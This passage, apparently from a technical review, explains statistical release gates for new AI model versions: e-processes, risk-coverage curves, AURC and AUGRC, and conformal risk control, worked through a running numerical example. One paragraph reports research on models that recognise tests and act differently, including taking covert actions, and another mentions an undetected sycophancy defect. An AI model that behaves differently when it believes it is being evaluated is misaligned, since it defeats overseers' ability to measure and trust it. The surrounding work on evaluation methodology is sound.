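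In their simulation, the naive rule promoted 29% to 42% of versions with a real 5-point drop. In 1,000 runs at each test size, AGO did no better by default, when it starts manual review at a risk of 0.5, promoting 29.8% to 43.9% of these versions. A stricter profile that starts review at 0.4 promoted 22.2% to 35.1% of them, but it also blocked 24% to 49% of unchanged versions or sent them to review.

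So most of the improvement came from moving the cut-off, and even the better setting let through more than a fifth of the worse versions. A company that wanted a 2% release threshold would need much more data. By a normal approximation, it would have to run about 1,100 test cases on each version for even half of unchanged versions to pass. Comparing the two versions question by question would reduce this number, because some questions are hard for both. AGO treats the two runs as independent, and Zeloni and colleagues leave the paired comparison to future work.

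*AgentAssay* (2026), a testing method for AI agents, uses the same regression probability but calls its middle outcome "inconclusive", as RAGWarrant does. Unlike "manual review", which implies that a person is needed, that label keeps more testing as an option.

### When the interval covers both thresholds

A gate can make this choice explicit. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a gate for company uses of generative AI that was piloted at a global bank. Each measure has two thresholds. The outer threshold is the minimum acceptable level, and the inner threshold is the level at which the company may expand the use without extra controls. Managers agree on both before anyone sees the results.

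The gate then compares the pessimistic end of the confidence interval with an outer and an inner threshold. If that end fails the outer threshold, the gate rejects the system. If it passes the outer threshold but fails the inner one, the company may use the system under conditions such as closer review. If it passes the inner threshold on every measure, the company may expand the system's use. When the interval covers both thresholds, the gate flags the measure as under-sampled, meaning more data is needed.

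The required number of graded items, n, depends on the expected score q and the gap d between the thresholds, with n ≥ 1.96² × q(1 − q)/d². A score of about 85% and a gap of 5 points require at least 196 items.

In the pilot, one model drafted credit memos and checked them against the bank's policy. It found 80% of the policy problems, which met the outer threshold of 75% but fell just short of the inner one, which required more than 80%. Applied mechanically, the rule therefore made the model's use conditional. The bank had not recorded how many items it graded, so nobody could calculate an interval for this score. Ali and colleagues conclude that the bank should grade more items.

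Even the recommended 196 items would not have been enough, because a score of 80% on that many items has a 95% interval of about 74% to 85%, which includes both thresholds. At the same score, the lower end of the interval would not exceed 75% until nearly 300 items had been graded. If the model's true score were exactly 80%, no amount of grading would show that it was above 80%. A gate that can require more data therefore needs a limit on testing, after which it sends unresolved cases to people.

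The published algorithm also needs a small correction. If an interval covers both thresholds, its lower end fails the outer one, so the algorithm returns "reject" along with the flag. According to the accompanying explanation, such a result calls for more samples instead of a verdict, and a gate should implement that rule.

### Testing until the candidate passes

Collecting more data raises the chance of a false pass if the team can stop as soon as it likes the result. Suppose an unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing a test. If the team runs the test up to 14 times on fresh data and releases the candidate after the first pass, the chance of a false pass is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. In the running example, a candidate with a failure rate at the 3% limit has a 1.6% chance of release after one 200-test run, but about a 20% chance of passing at least one of 14 runs.

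Repeated testing can produce a false pass even when no one intends to cheat. A team may rerun a test because a server failed, or resubmit a candidate after a fix that changed nothing. The gate should at least combine the results of all runs instead of using only the latest. This reduces the problem because each check then shares most of its data with the one before, but the chance of a false pass still rises with every check.

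One solution is to divide the allowed error by the number of looks at the results. With 14 looks and a total error of 5%, each look gets 0.36%, which raises the number of clean tests needed for a 3% limit from 99 to 185. But the team must decide on the number of looks in advance, and it usually can't know when it will want another.

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often the team checks it. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains it as a betting game. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the candidate is unsafe. The bets must be fair or unfavourable to the gambler if that hypothesis is true, so a large gain is evidence against it.

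In the running example, the hypothesis is that the failure rate is at least 3%. Suppose the gambler bets that the rate is really 1%. The game then works as follows:

1. After a pass, multiply the money by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02.
2. After a failure, multiply it by 0.01/0.03, or one third.
3. Release the candidate if the money ever reaches 20.

If the true failure rate is 3%, the average multiplier is 0.97 × (0.99/0.97) + 0.03 × (0.01/0.03) = 1. At higher failure rates the average is below 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit from any unsafe candidate.

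The release rule relies on *Ville's inequality*, which limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20 if the hypothesis is true. No strategy for quitting can make a fair game profitable, so the average amount of money is at most 1 whenever the gambler stops, even if that is the moment the money reaches 20. Money also can't be negative, so if it reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would push the average above 1. For any allowed error α, the money must reach 1/α.

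With these bets, a candidate with 2 failures in 200 tests leaves the gambler with 6.3 units, and one with 4 failures in 400 leaves 40. The gate would release only the second candidate at the 5% level, and neither at the 2% level, which requires 50 units. A candidate with no failures needs 147 tests at the 5% level, and the team can look at the results as often as it wants. The same candidate would need 99 tests with a single planned look and 185 with 14 planned looks.

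The choice of bet also affects which candidates pass. A gambler who bets on 1% loses money in the long run if the true rate is above about 1.8%, so sound candidates with rates between 1.8% and 3% will probably never pass. Spreading the money over several bets reduces this risk, but the company will still need reviewers for candidates close to the limit.

The 5% here is the chance that the gate releases a candidate given that the candidate is unsafe, whereas p is the chance that a candidate is unsafe given its results, so a company can't simply enter its 2% release threshold as α. For example, if 8% of candidates are unsafe and the gate releases 5% of those and 80% of the sound ones, only about 0.5% of released candidates are unsafe.

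*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends e-processes to audits in which the auditor chooses each new test after seeing earlier results. People normally look for faults this way, and the simple beta-binomial calculation doesn't cover it.

### How long to search for new kinds of failure

A team can also use an e-process to decide when it has found most of the ways a system fails. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure that testers haven't seen. Its e-process works like a gambler who bets that this chance is below a chosen limit and loses money whenever a new kind of failure appears.

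The betting game starts badly because almost every early failure is of a new kind. Li and colleagues therefore spread the money over bets of different sizes that start at different times. This works because the chance of a new kind of failure can only fall as testers find more kinds. A limit on that chance that held for earlier sessions still holds for later ones, provided the system and its users stay the same.

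One test of the method used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. The chance of a new kind of failure began at about 15%, and showing that it had fallen below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions. Many teams would find that a lot of testing for a modest result. The limit also doesn't account for how bad the unseen failures are, so a misnamed file counts the same as a deleted database.

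### A release rule for repeated attempts

In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) apply an e-process to single outputs. A language model writes a program, a set of tests scores it, and the model tries again. Repeated attempts give a wrong program many chances to score well by luck, so releasing a program after one high score is risky. Their solution is a "release wrapper", a decision rule placed around an existing system without changing it.

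The wrapper first collects a reference pool of wrong programs that scored well. For each new score, it calculates the share of the pool that scored at least as well, counting the new program as a member. A small share is evidence that the program is right. The wrapper uses a betting method to combine the shares into a running measure of evidence, and releases the program once that measure reaches 1/α. If that doesn't happen within ten attempts, it abstains.

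Cho and Sun tested this on Python problems with a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The wrapper received the results of 30 tests per problem, and another 70 hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. The model never wrote a correct program for 30 of the problems, so any release on those was an error. It wrote at least one correct program for each of the other 148.

| Rule | Released on the 30 unsolved problems | Released on the 148 solved problems |
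|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence is high | 77% | 78% |
| Score is high and stable | 23% | 93% |
| One small share, at the 20% level | 7% | 99% |
| One small share, at the 10% level | 0% | 0% |
| Wrapper, at the 20% level | 3% | 80% |
| Wrapper, at the 10% level | 0% | 77% |

The rule that needs one small share cannot release any program at the 10% level, because 24 of the 170 wrong programs in the pool had passed all 30 visible tests. Even a perfect score therefore gives a share of 25/171, or 14.6%. The wrapper can still release programs because it combines moderate evidence from several attempts. On one problem, the model wrote a correct program on every attempt from the second onwards, and each perfect score multiplied the money by about 1.56. The money passed 10 at the seventh attempt, and the wrapper released the program.

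The guarantee depends on what Cho and Sun call failure-side calibration dominance. On a problem the system can't solve, high scores must be no more likely at each attempt than they are in the pool, whatever happened in earlier attempts. This assumption is hard to believe when a model keeps making the same mistake. On another problem, the model scored 96.7% on all ten attempts and was wrong every time, yet the money grew by 18.5% per attempt, to 5.5. The wrapper didn't release the program only because it ran out of attempts. At that rate, the money would have passed the 10 needed for release at the fourteenth attempt. At the 20% level, which requires only 5 units, the wrapper's one release on an unsolved problem came at the tenth attempt, so it was probably this problem.

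Ten attempts that repeat the same mistake do not count as ten pieces of evidence. Cho and Sun calculate how much small violations of the assumption weaken the guarantee. If each attempt's probabilities are off by at most ε and one bet can multiply the money by at most M, the error limit over T attempts rises from α to α(1 + Mε)^T. With ε at 5%, M at 3 and ten attempts, a 10% limit becomes 40%. The absence of errors on the 30 unsolved problems is encouraging, but it only puts the true error rate below about 10%.

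Using the wrapper for whole model versions would be even harder. The running example has only 32 unsafe candidates for a reference pool, and some of them would be too obviously bad to include. A team that resubmits nearly the same version each week would also repeat the same mistakes.

### What more tests cannot fix

All these methods account for random sampling error, which shrinks as the number of tests grows. If an error affects every test in the same way, running more tests narrows the range of uncertainty around the estimate without correcting the error.

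The grader is one source of such errors. AGO may use a language model's grades to block a release only after that model passes a check against human labels. Zeloni and colleagues tested how well two judges could spot answers that the source documents didn't support, using 1,200 answers from a public benchmark. They measured the AUROC, which here is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen supported answer above a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing gives 0.5. The cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 0.603, and GPT-4o scored 0.783. GPT-4.1-nano's output didn't reveal the problem, because it always used the right format and gave plausible explanations. GPT-4o's score also varied by subject, from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on expert questions.

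Newer judges may do better, but a company still has to check them on its own material. AGO requires at least 100 labelled cases for a serious check, and a new check whenever the judge changes. A bad judge can reverse a decision. Suppose the judge in the running example misses half of all failures. A true failure rate of 3% then looks like 1.5%, and the probability of a breach after 4 recorded failures in 400 tests rises from 0.7% to 28%.

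People can correct a language model judge's mistakes without reviewing every candidate. In prediction-powered inference, which both Ali and colleagues and Li and colleagues use, a language model grades everything and people grade a random sample. The average difference between the two sets of grades in the sample is then used to correct the overall result. In the search for new kinds of failure, this method reduced the number of human labels from 3,045 to 896 but increased sessions from 3,045 to 8,943. It is worthwhile when the extra sessions cost less than the expert labels they replace. The sample should include outputs from the new version, because a judge may make different mistakes on different versions, a possibility that *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) sets out to test.

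The tests may also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy when it launched the GPT-4o update, and running its existing tests more times wouldn't have measured it. Kaur uses a constructed example to show that a system can pass every test and fail most of the time in use, if all the harm comes from a kind of request that is almost absent from the tests but common among users. A clean result is evidence about deployment only if the company has reason to think that the tests resemble it. When Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user requests, the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. This comparison is a weaker criticism of the benchmarks than it seems, because their prompts are meant to resemble attacks, and ordinary requests show little about what attackers send.

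Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this could bias results in either direction. A model might behave well because it is being checked, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting findings on how much this matters in practice. In one study, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. In another, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. If the effect is real for a given candidate, increasing the number of recognisable tests from 400 to 4,000 would not remove the bias.

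More realistic tests can reduce this problem and the previous one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next reply. The new model's rate of bad replies in this test was a useful forecast of its rate after release. The model also seemed to suspect it was being tested about as often as it did in real use, which was not the case in traditional evaluations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has started using the method in its safety reviews. But the method can only replay what people asked the earlier model, so it may miss new kinds of requests that users make because the new model is more capable.

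## Drawing the risk–coverage curve and choosing a deferral rate

A *risk–coverage curve* shows what each possible release threshold on the risk score would have done to past candidates, so people can use it even if they can't agree on how bad a false release is. It plots selective risk against coverage, which here counts only automatic releases. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named the trade-off between the two, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to modern neural networks.

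### How to draw the curve

The company needs a risk score for each past candidate and a record of how each one turned out. (It often won't know the outcome for candidates it blocked, which is a problem for later audits.) The procedure is short:

1. Sort the candidates from safest-looking to riskiest.
2. Put the cut-off after the first candidate, treat everything before the cut-off as released, and calculate coverage and selective risk.
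3. Move the cut-off along by one candidate and repeat until every candidate is released.
4. Plot selective risk against coverage.

In the running example, all candidates in a band have the same score, so the curve has only four points. The table also shows what reviewers would receive if the gate deferred everything it didn't release, as it does with the cost-based thresholds of 2% and 80%.

| Bands released | Coverage | False releases | Selective risk | Candidates in the queue | Unsafe candidates in the queue |
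|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | none | 400 | 32 (8%) |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.5% | 200 | 31 (15.5%) |
| 1–2 | 75% | 4 | 1.3% | 100 | 28 (28%) |
| 1–3 | 90% | 12 | 3.3% | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| All | 100% | 32 | 8% | 0 | 0 |

Deferring more candidates catches more unsafe ones, but a smaller share of the candidates that reviewers see are unsafe. That share falls from half at a deferral rate of 10% to about one in six at 50%. The company should look at both columns, because reviewers who rarely find anything may become less careful, and the table's false releases include only candidates that skip review, not unsafe ones that reviewers miss.

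A company that insists on zero selective risk, at the far left of the curve, may have to defer every case to people. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied an idealised setting in which some classifier makes no mistakes. They showed that even then, for some data, a learner restricted to straight-line boundaries must reject every case to be certain of making no errors. In the running example, the safest-looking band already contains an unsafe candidate, so ruling out false releases would mean sending every candidate to people and relying on them to catch all the unsafe ones.

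### Ranking and calibration

The shape of the curve depends only on how the score ranks candidates. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume only that the score ranks cases. They compared two confidence scores for image classification on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. One was the network's highest output, and the other measured how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. At 60% coverage, the error rate was about 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

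Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure a score by its distance from a perfect ranking, which accepts every correct case before any wrong one. A perfect ranking of the 400 past candidates would release all 368 sound ones first, so its selective risk would be zero up to 92% coverage. The company's score has a selective risk of 3.3% at 90% coverage. Some of that gap may be impossible to close, because two candidates can produce the same evidence and still turn out differently. The rest comes from a poor score, too little data or changes in the kind of case that arrives.

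Recalibrating the probabilities doesn't close the gap if it leaves the cases in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot tested this with three image classifiers. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it reordered the cases. Rabanser and Papernot also warn against sorting scores into a few bins, since that discards the order within each bin. The company in the running example does this with its four bands. If it has a finer score underneath, it should draw the curve from that score.

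A cost-based threshold needs calibrated probabilities. If the gate halved every risk estimate, the order would stay the same, and so would the curve, but the 2% threshold would wrongly release band 2. If it doubled every estimate, band 4 would appear 100% unsafe, and the gate would block the whole band, including its 20 sound candidates. A company that picks its cut-off from the curve avoids both mistakes because it uses the recorded outcomes instead of the reported probabilities.

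Deferring at the right rate is no evidence of a good ranking either. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to solve a problem or delegate it. One version of a small model chose to solve 82.4% of maths problems, almost exactly the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right. Attempting every problem would have been the right choice 81.8% of the time. A version trained by reinforcement learning made the right choice 87.8% of the time.

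### The area under the curve and its rivals

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the *area under the risk–coverage curve* (AURC). It is the average selective risk over all cut-offs, so lower is better. The usual formula, given in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), assumes that no two cases have the same score. If the company orders tied candidates randomly, its AURC is about 1.4%, compared with 8% for a useless ranking and 0.3% for a perfect one.

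This average includes many cut-offs that the company would never use. In the running example, about 40% of the area comes from coverage above 90%, where the gate would release candidates from a band in which half are unsafe. Some studies don't state which range they averaged over. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result and had to calculate the area both over the full curve and up to 73.7% coverage. For one combination of model and question set, the earlier claim held only over the shorter range.

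AURC also depends heavily on the few errors that look safest. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that it is an average of all errors, each with a weight set by its rank. If an unsafe candidate is in position p out of n, counting from the safest, its weight is

1/p + 1/(p + 1) + … + 1/n

because it counts as one error among p releases at the first cut-off that includes it, one among p + 1 at the next, and so on. With 400 candidates, the weight is 6.6 for the safest-looking candidate, about 0.7 for one in the middle and 0.0025 for the last. The single unsafe candidate in band 1 could therefore move the company's AURC from 1.2% to 2.7% depending on its exact position within the band, although it would be one false release in every case.

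*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) reports this problem in real data. On a standard set of small images, a system with lower accuracy and a worse ranking got the better AURC because of a few confident errors, many of them on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. A company's record of past candidates can also contain wrong labels, for example when someone blames a release for a failure that began elsewhere.

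Traub and colleagues' alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of false releases at each cut-off by all candidates instead of only the released ones, then averages the results. An error's weight falls by the same amount with each place down the confidence ranking. In the running example, AUGRC is 1.1%, and moving the unsafe candidate within band 1 keeps it between 1.0% and 1.1%. When Traub and colleagues used AUGRC to rank 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the top three changed on five.

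AUGRC can be written in terms of a, the share of cases that are sound, and the AUROC, here the chance that a random unsafe candidate looks riskier than a random sound one:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

When a company compares two scores on the same past candidates, a is the same for both, so AUGRC ranks them exactly as AUROC does. For this reason, *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) doesn't treat AUGRC as independent evidence.

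| Measure | Running example | Perfect ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 1.4% | 0.3% | 8% |
| Excess AURC (AURC minus that of a perfect ranking) | 1.1% | 0% | 7.7% |
| Normalised AURC (excess AURC scaled from 0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0 | 1 |
| AUGRC | 1.1% | 0.3% | 4% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Highest coverage with selective risk of at most 1%, whole bands only for the example | 50% | 93% | 0% |

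The measure in the last row is usually the most useful for a release gate, because it describes a policy the company could adopt. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) reports it alongside the area, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the reverse, the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. Whole-curve measures can give a different ranking from these. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a policy that was better at 50–70% coverage but worse at 80%, so its area looked good even though it was the wrong choice for anyone operating at 80%. In one experiment in *One Score, Two Decisions*, one score did better over the whole curve while the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at the chosen operating point, though neither difference was conclusive.

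A gate with a separate check for unfamiliar candidates has two cut-offs to set, and many pairs of cut-offs give the same coverage. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to this case by taking the lowest risk found at each level of coverage, and describes the result as an optimistic bound. With only 32 unsafe candidates on record, the bound would probably be very optimistic, because the pair with the lowest measured risk will often have got there partly by chance.

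### When the score is confidently wrong

Moving the threshold can't fix a score that rates unsafe candidates the same as the safest ones. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in language models that answer questions. The researchers gave four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) 1,000 questions from each of three sets: general trivia, biomedical research and medical exams. For each model and set, they used 700 questions for training, 150 to set thresholds and 150 for testing.

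The strongest entropy score tested was *semantic entropy*. The model answers the same question ten times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. If all ten mean the same thing, entropy is zero and the system answers. The system abstains when the answers spread over many groups, because entropy is then high.

On trivia, semantic entropy ranked answers fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.88. But one model, Qwen3 4B, gave many wrong answers with entropy at or near zero because it repeated the same mistake. No threshold could separate these from correct answers with the same score. Phillips and colleagues call this a risk floor. On the biomedical questions, none of the entropy scores brought Ministral 8B's error rate down to 15% without abstention on nearly every question.

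They then set thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 30% and checked the actual error rates. With semantic entropy, the actual rates missed the target by an average of 8 percentage points on trivia, 11 on biomedical questions and 41 on medical exams. The last figure exaggerates the problem, because the measure used the model's overall error rate, around 80% on that set, whenever a threshold rejected every question.

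The study also shows how AUROC can hide such failures. It tested semantic entropy and a *correctness probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. For Gemma 3 4B on trivia, both had an AUROC of 0.752, but semantic entropy missed its targets by an average of 21.5 points and the probe by 7.4. The 21.5-point average is very uncertain because there were 150 test questions, but a company would care about a difference of that kind.

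Phillips and colleagues recommend combining the probe with entropy, and report that this generally helped across their three entropy scores. But compared with semantic entropy alone, adding the probe reduced the excess AURC in only 7 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. It helped Qwen and Gemma on all three sets and made Llama 3.2 3B worse on all three. The evidence that entropy can fail at strict targets is therefore stronger than the evidence that adding the probe helps, and larger models may fail differently.

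A release gate can have the same problem if its tests don't measure the defect that matters, as happened with sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. Suppose 8 of the 20 unsafe candidates in band 4 had a defect of this kind and landed in band 1 instead, trading places with 8 sound ones. The total number of unsafe candidates is still 32, but the curve is very different:

| Coverage | Selective risk, original score | Selective risk, with 8 hidden defects |
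|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 100% | 8% | 8% |

The gate can no longer get selective risk below 4%, and raising the deferral rate from 25% to 50% slightly increases it. Reviewers see the nine unsafe candidates in band 1 only if the company sends them the whole band. A curve that stays flat or rises towards the left is a sign that a stricter threshold would mostly add reviews and that the company needs different evidence, such as a new test or expert conversations with the model.

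### Reading off an operating point

The company can use the curve to apply either of the caps that Franc and colleagues analyse. To cap selective risk, it draws a horizontal line at the cap and takes the highest coverage at which the curve is below that line. To cap the deferral rate, it draws a vertical line at the lowest coverage the cap allows and reads off the risk there.

Applying the cost rule takes one more step, because the release threshold of 2% is not a height on the curve. The curve shows the average risk of everything released so far, while the cost rule concerns the next candidates to be released. Their risk is the number of extra false releases divided by the number of extra releases. It can also be calculated from two points on the curve:

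(0.75 × 1.33% − 0.50 × 0.5%) / 0.25 = 3%

The risk in band 2 is above 2%, so the company should stop at 50% coverage. If it instead stopped where the curve itself reaches 2%, at about 79% coverage, it would release all of band 2 and 17 or 18 candidates from band 3, where 13% are unsafe.

The average can also hide differences between kinds of candidate. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a single threshold to keep a model's error rate on multiple-choice questions below 10%. After a moderate change in the mix of questions, the error rate within groups exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. The same could happen at a company that starts submitting more new base models and fewer prompt changes. A separate curve for each kind of candidate would show the differences, but only for kinds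 with enough data. Salem and colleagues don't set a threshold for any group with fewer than 30 cases.

### How wide the error bars are

Each point on the curve is estimated from a limited number of releases, with the fewest at the left end. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting risk estimates based on fewer than 50 accepted cases. Even if 50 releases include no unsafe candidate, the true risk could still be about 7%.

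The usual error bars, which rely on a normal approximation, work badly here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested them on simulated evaluations with up to 100 questions. The intervals were generally too narrow, and they had zero width when a model got every question right or every question wrong. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data, had similar problems. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistics packages include, or a Bayesian interval from the beta distribution.

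Band 1 had one unsafe candidate among 200. The Wilson interval for its risk extends to 2.8%, so the record doesn't show whether the risk is below the 2% threshold. The usual formula gives a range from −0.5% to 1.5%, which suggests that the risk is safely below the threshold, but a negative risk is impossible.

| Coverage | Unsafe among released | Selective risk | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
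| 50% | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 75% | 4 of 300 | 1.3% | 0.5% to 3.4% |
| 90% | 12 of 360 | 3.3% | 1.9% to 5.7% |
| 100% | 32 of 400 | 8% | 5.7% to 11.1% |

If the company picks a cut-off because the curve looks good there, the true risk will tend to be somewhat higher than estimated, which is one reason to use the finite-sample bounds of conformal methods. More data would also help. Two unsafe candidates among 400 in band 1 would lower the top of the interval to 1.8%, but at 8 new candidates a week, half of them in band 1, collecting the other 200 would take about a year.

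To choose a deferral rate in the meantime, the company mainly has to decide whether to review or release band 2. The band had 3 unsafe candidates out of 100, which gives an interval of 1.0% to 8.5% for the true risk and includes the 2% threshold. Reviewing the band wastes 1 unit per candidate if the true risk is 1.0%, while releasing it wastes 6.5 units per candidate if the risk is 8.5%. The company should keep band 2 in review, for a deferral rate of 50%, as long as its reviewers can handle about four candidates a week.

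## Guarantees from conformal methods, and what they assume

Conformal methods use past cases to set a threshold so that a stated error limit also holds for the next case. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing them in the late 1990s. These methods suit a release gate because they work with a few dozen past cases and don't need calibrated probabilities. If the risk score is bad, the gate releases fewer candidates, but the limit still holds. However, the limit holds only if the new candidate is exchangeable with the past ones, and people often assume it covers more than it does.

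### Ranking a candidate against past unsafe ones

The company in the running example has 32 unsafe candidates on record. Suppose a new candidate is also unsafe and exchangeable with them. Before it is scored, it is equally likely to take any of the 33 places in a ranking from safest-looking to riskiest-looking, so the chance that it looks safer than all the others is 1 in 33, or about 3%. A gate that releases only candidates that look safer than every past unsafe one will therefore release about 3% of unsafe candidates.

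The *conformal p-value* generalises this argument. If the record contains n unsafe candidates, and k of them look at least as safe as the new one, then

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

The gate releases the candidate if p is no higher than the chosen limit. With 32 unsafe candidates, p is 3.0%, 6.1%, 9.1% and 12.1% when k is 0, 1, 2 and 3. A 5% limit therefore allows a release only if the candidate looks safer than all 32, while a 10% limit also allows one if up to two of them look at least as safe as the candidate.

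The added 1 counts the new candidate. Without it, a company with a single unsafe candidate on record could claim a limit of 0% by releasing every candidate that looked safer than that one. The added 1 also means that p can never be lower than 1/(n + 1), so with a 5% limit the gate can't release anything until the record contains at least 19 unsafe candidates. A 1% limit requires at least 99, which would take this company about three years to collect.

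Coarse scores make this worse. Every candidate in band 1 ties with the one unsafe candidate already there, so its p-value is 2/33, or 6.1%. The gate therefore releases nothing at a 5% limit. At 10%, it releases band 1 but not band 2, whose p-value is 5/33, or 15%. If a finer score placed the unsafe candidate in the middle of band 1, the gate could release the safer half of the band even at 5%.

### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

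The p-value limits the *miss rate*, the share of unsafe candidates that the gate releases. It does not limit selective risk, the share of released candidates that are unsafe. The two rates have the same numerator, the number of false releases, but different denominators.

Suppose the share of unsafe submissions rises from 8% to 30% next year, but unsafe and sound candidates each look the same as before. The miss rate for a gate that releases band 1 stays at about 3%, because it depends only on how unsafe candidates score, while selective risk rises from 0.5% to 2.4%. A limit on the miss rate is therefore more robust than a limit on selective risk, since it only requires the new unsafe candidates to be exchangeable with the old ones. But customers see only released models, so they will care more about selective risk.

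Some methods limit a third rate, the number of false releases divided by *all* candidates. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) does this for a language model that solves maths problems under a tight length limit and withholds answers it is unsure of. On one set of hard problems, Chen and Li aimed for wrong answers on at most 6.5% of all problems and got 5.8%. But the model submitted answers to only about 22% of the problems, so about a quarter of its submitted answers were wrong. Chen and Li say that the rate they limit differs from the error rate among submitted answers, but a reader who saw only "risk controlled at 6.5%" could easily miss the difference.

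Chen and Li set their cut-off by *conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced as a generalisation of the ranking argument. When each error counts as 1, it picks the loosest threshold for which

(errors on past cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

Here n is the number of past cases of every kind. If the company caps false releases at 2.5% of all candidates, releasing bands 1 and 2 gives 5/401, or 1.2%, which is within the cap, but adding band 3 raises it to 13/401, or 3.2%. The gate therefore releases only bands 1 and 2, which contain 75% of candidates.

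### Why a stricter gate can have a higher selective risk

The proof for conformal risk control requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss on any case. Both the miss rate and the share of false releases among all candidates meet this condition, because a stricter gate can only remove releases. Selective risk does not meet it, because it can rise as the gate gets stricter. Suppose the unsafe candidate in band 1 is the 20th safest-looking of the 400. Tightening the gate from releasing the first 200 to releasing only the first 20 raises selective risk from 0.5% to 5%.

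Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, explain the problem by scoring each released case. With a limit of α, each released error adds 1 − α to a total, each released correct answer subtracts α, and withheld cases add nothing. Selective risk is within the limit exactly when the total is zero or less. For the company's 300 candidates in bands 1 and 2, of which 4 are unsafe, an α of 2.5% gives a total of 4 × 0.975 − 296 × 0.025, or −3.5. A stricter gate lowers the total when it removes an unsafe candidate but raises it when it removes a sound one.

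The proof assumes that a stricter threshold is always safer. The added 1 in the formula makes the chosen threshold at least as strict as the one the company would have picked if it had already known the new candidate's outcome. If the assumption fails, the chosen threshold can be stricter than that one but less safe.

The failure can be severe. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues give an artificial example in which every threshold but the strictest is equally bad, and the results at different thresholds are independent. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) derives a formula for the resulting error. Suppose the bad thresholds have a true loss of 20%, the limit is 10% and there are 100 past cases. Each bad threshold has a 0.23% chance of passing by luck. With 10 thresholds to choose from, the expected loss is about 0.5%. With 1,000, the method picks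 a bad threshold 90% of the time, and the expected loss is 18%. Real thresholds overlap, since neighbouring ones release nearly the same candidates, so the damage is usually smaller. But a company that tries many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes takes the same kind of risk.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by using a hypothesis test for each threshold. The company chooses a risk limit α and an allowed chance of error δ. It then tests the hypothesis that a threshold's true risk is above α, and may use the threshold only if it can reject that hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold it approves has a true risk within the limit. This guarantee holds whether or not the risk falls as the gate gets stricter.

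Testing several thresholds gives several chances of a false approval. The simple solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. *Fixed-sequence testing* instead tests each threshold at the full δ. The company decides the order of the tests before looking at any outcomes, usually starting with the threshold it expects to be safest, and stops at the first failure. It can approve a bad threshold only if it approves the first bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most δ.

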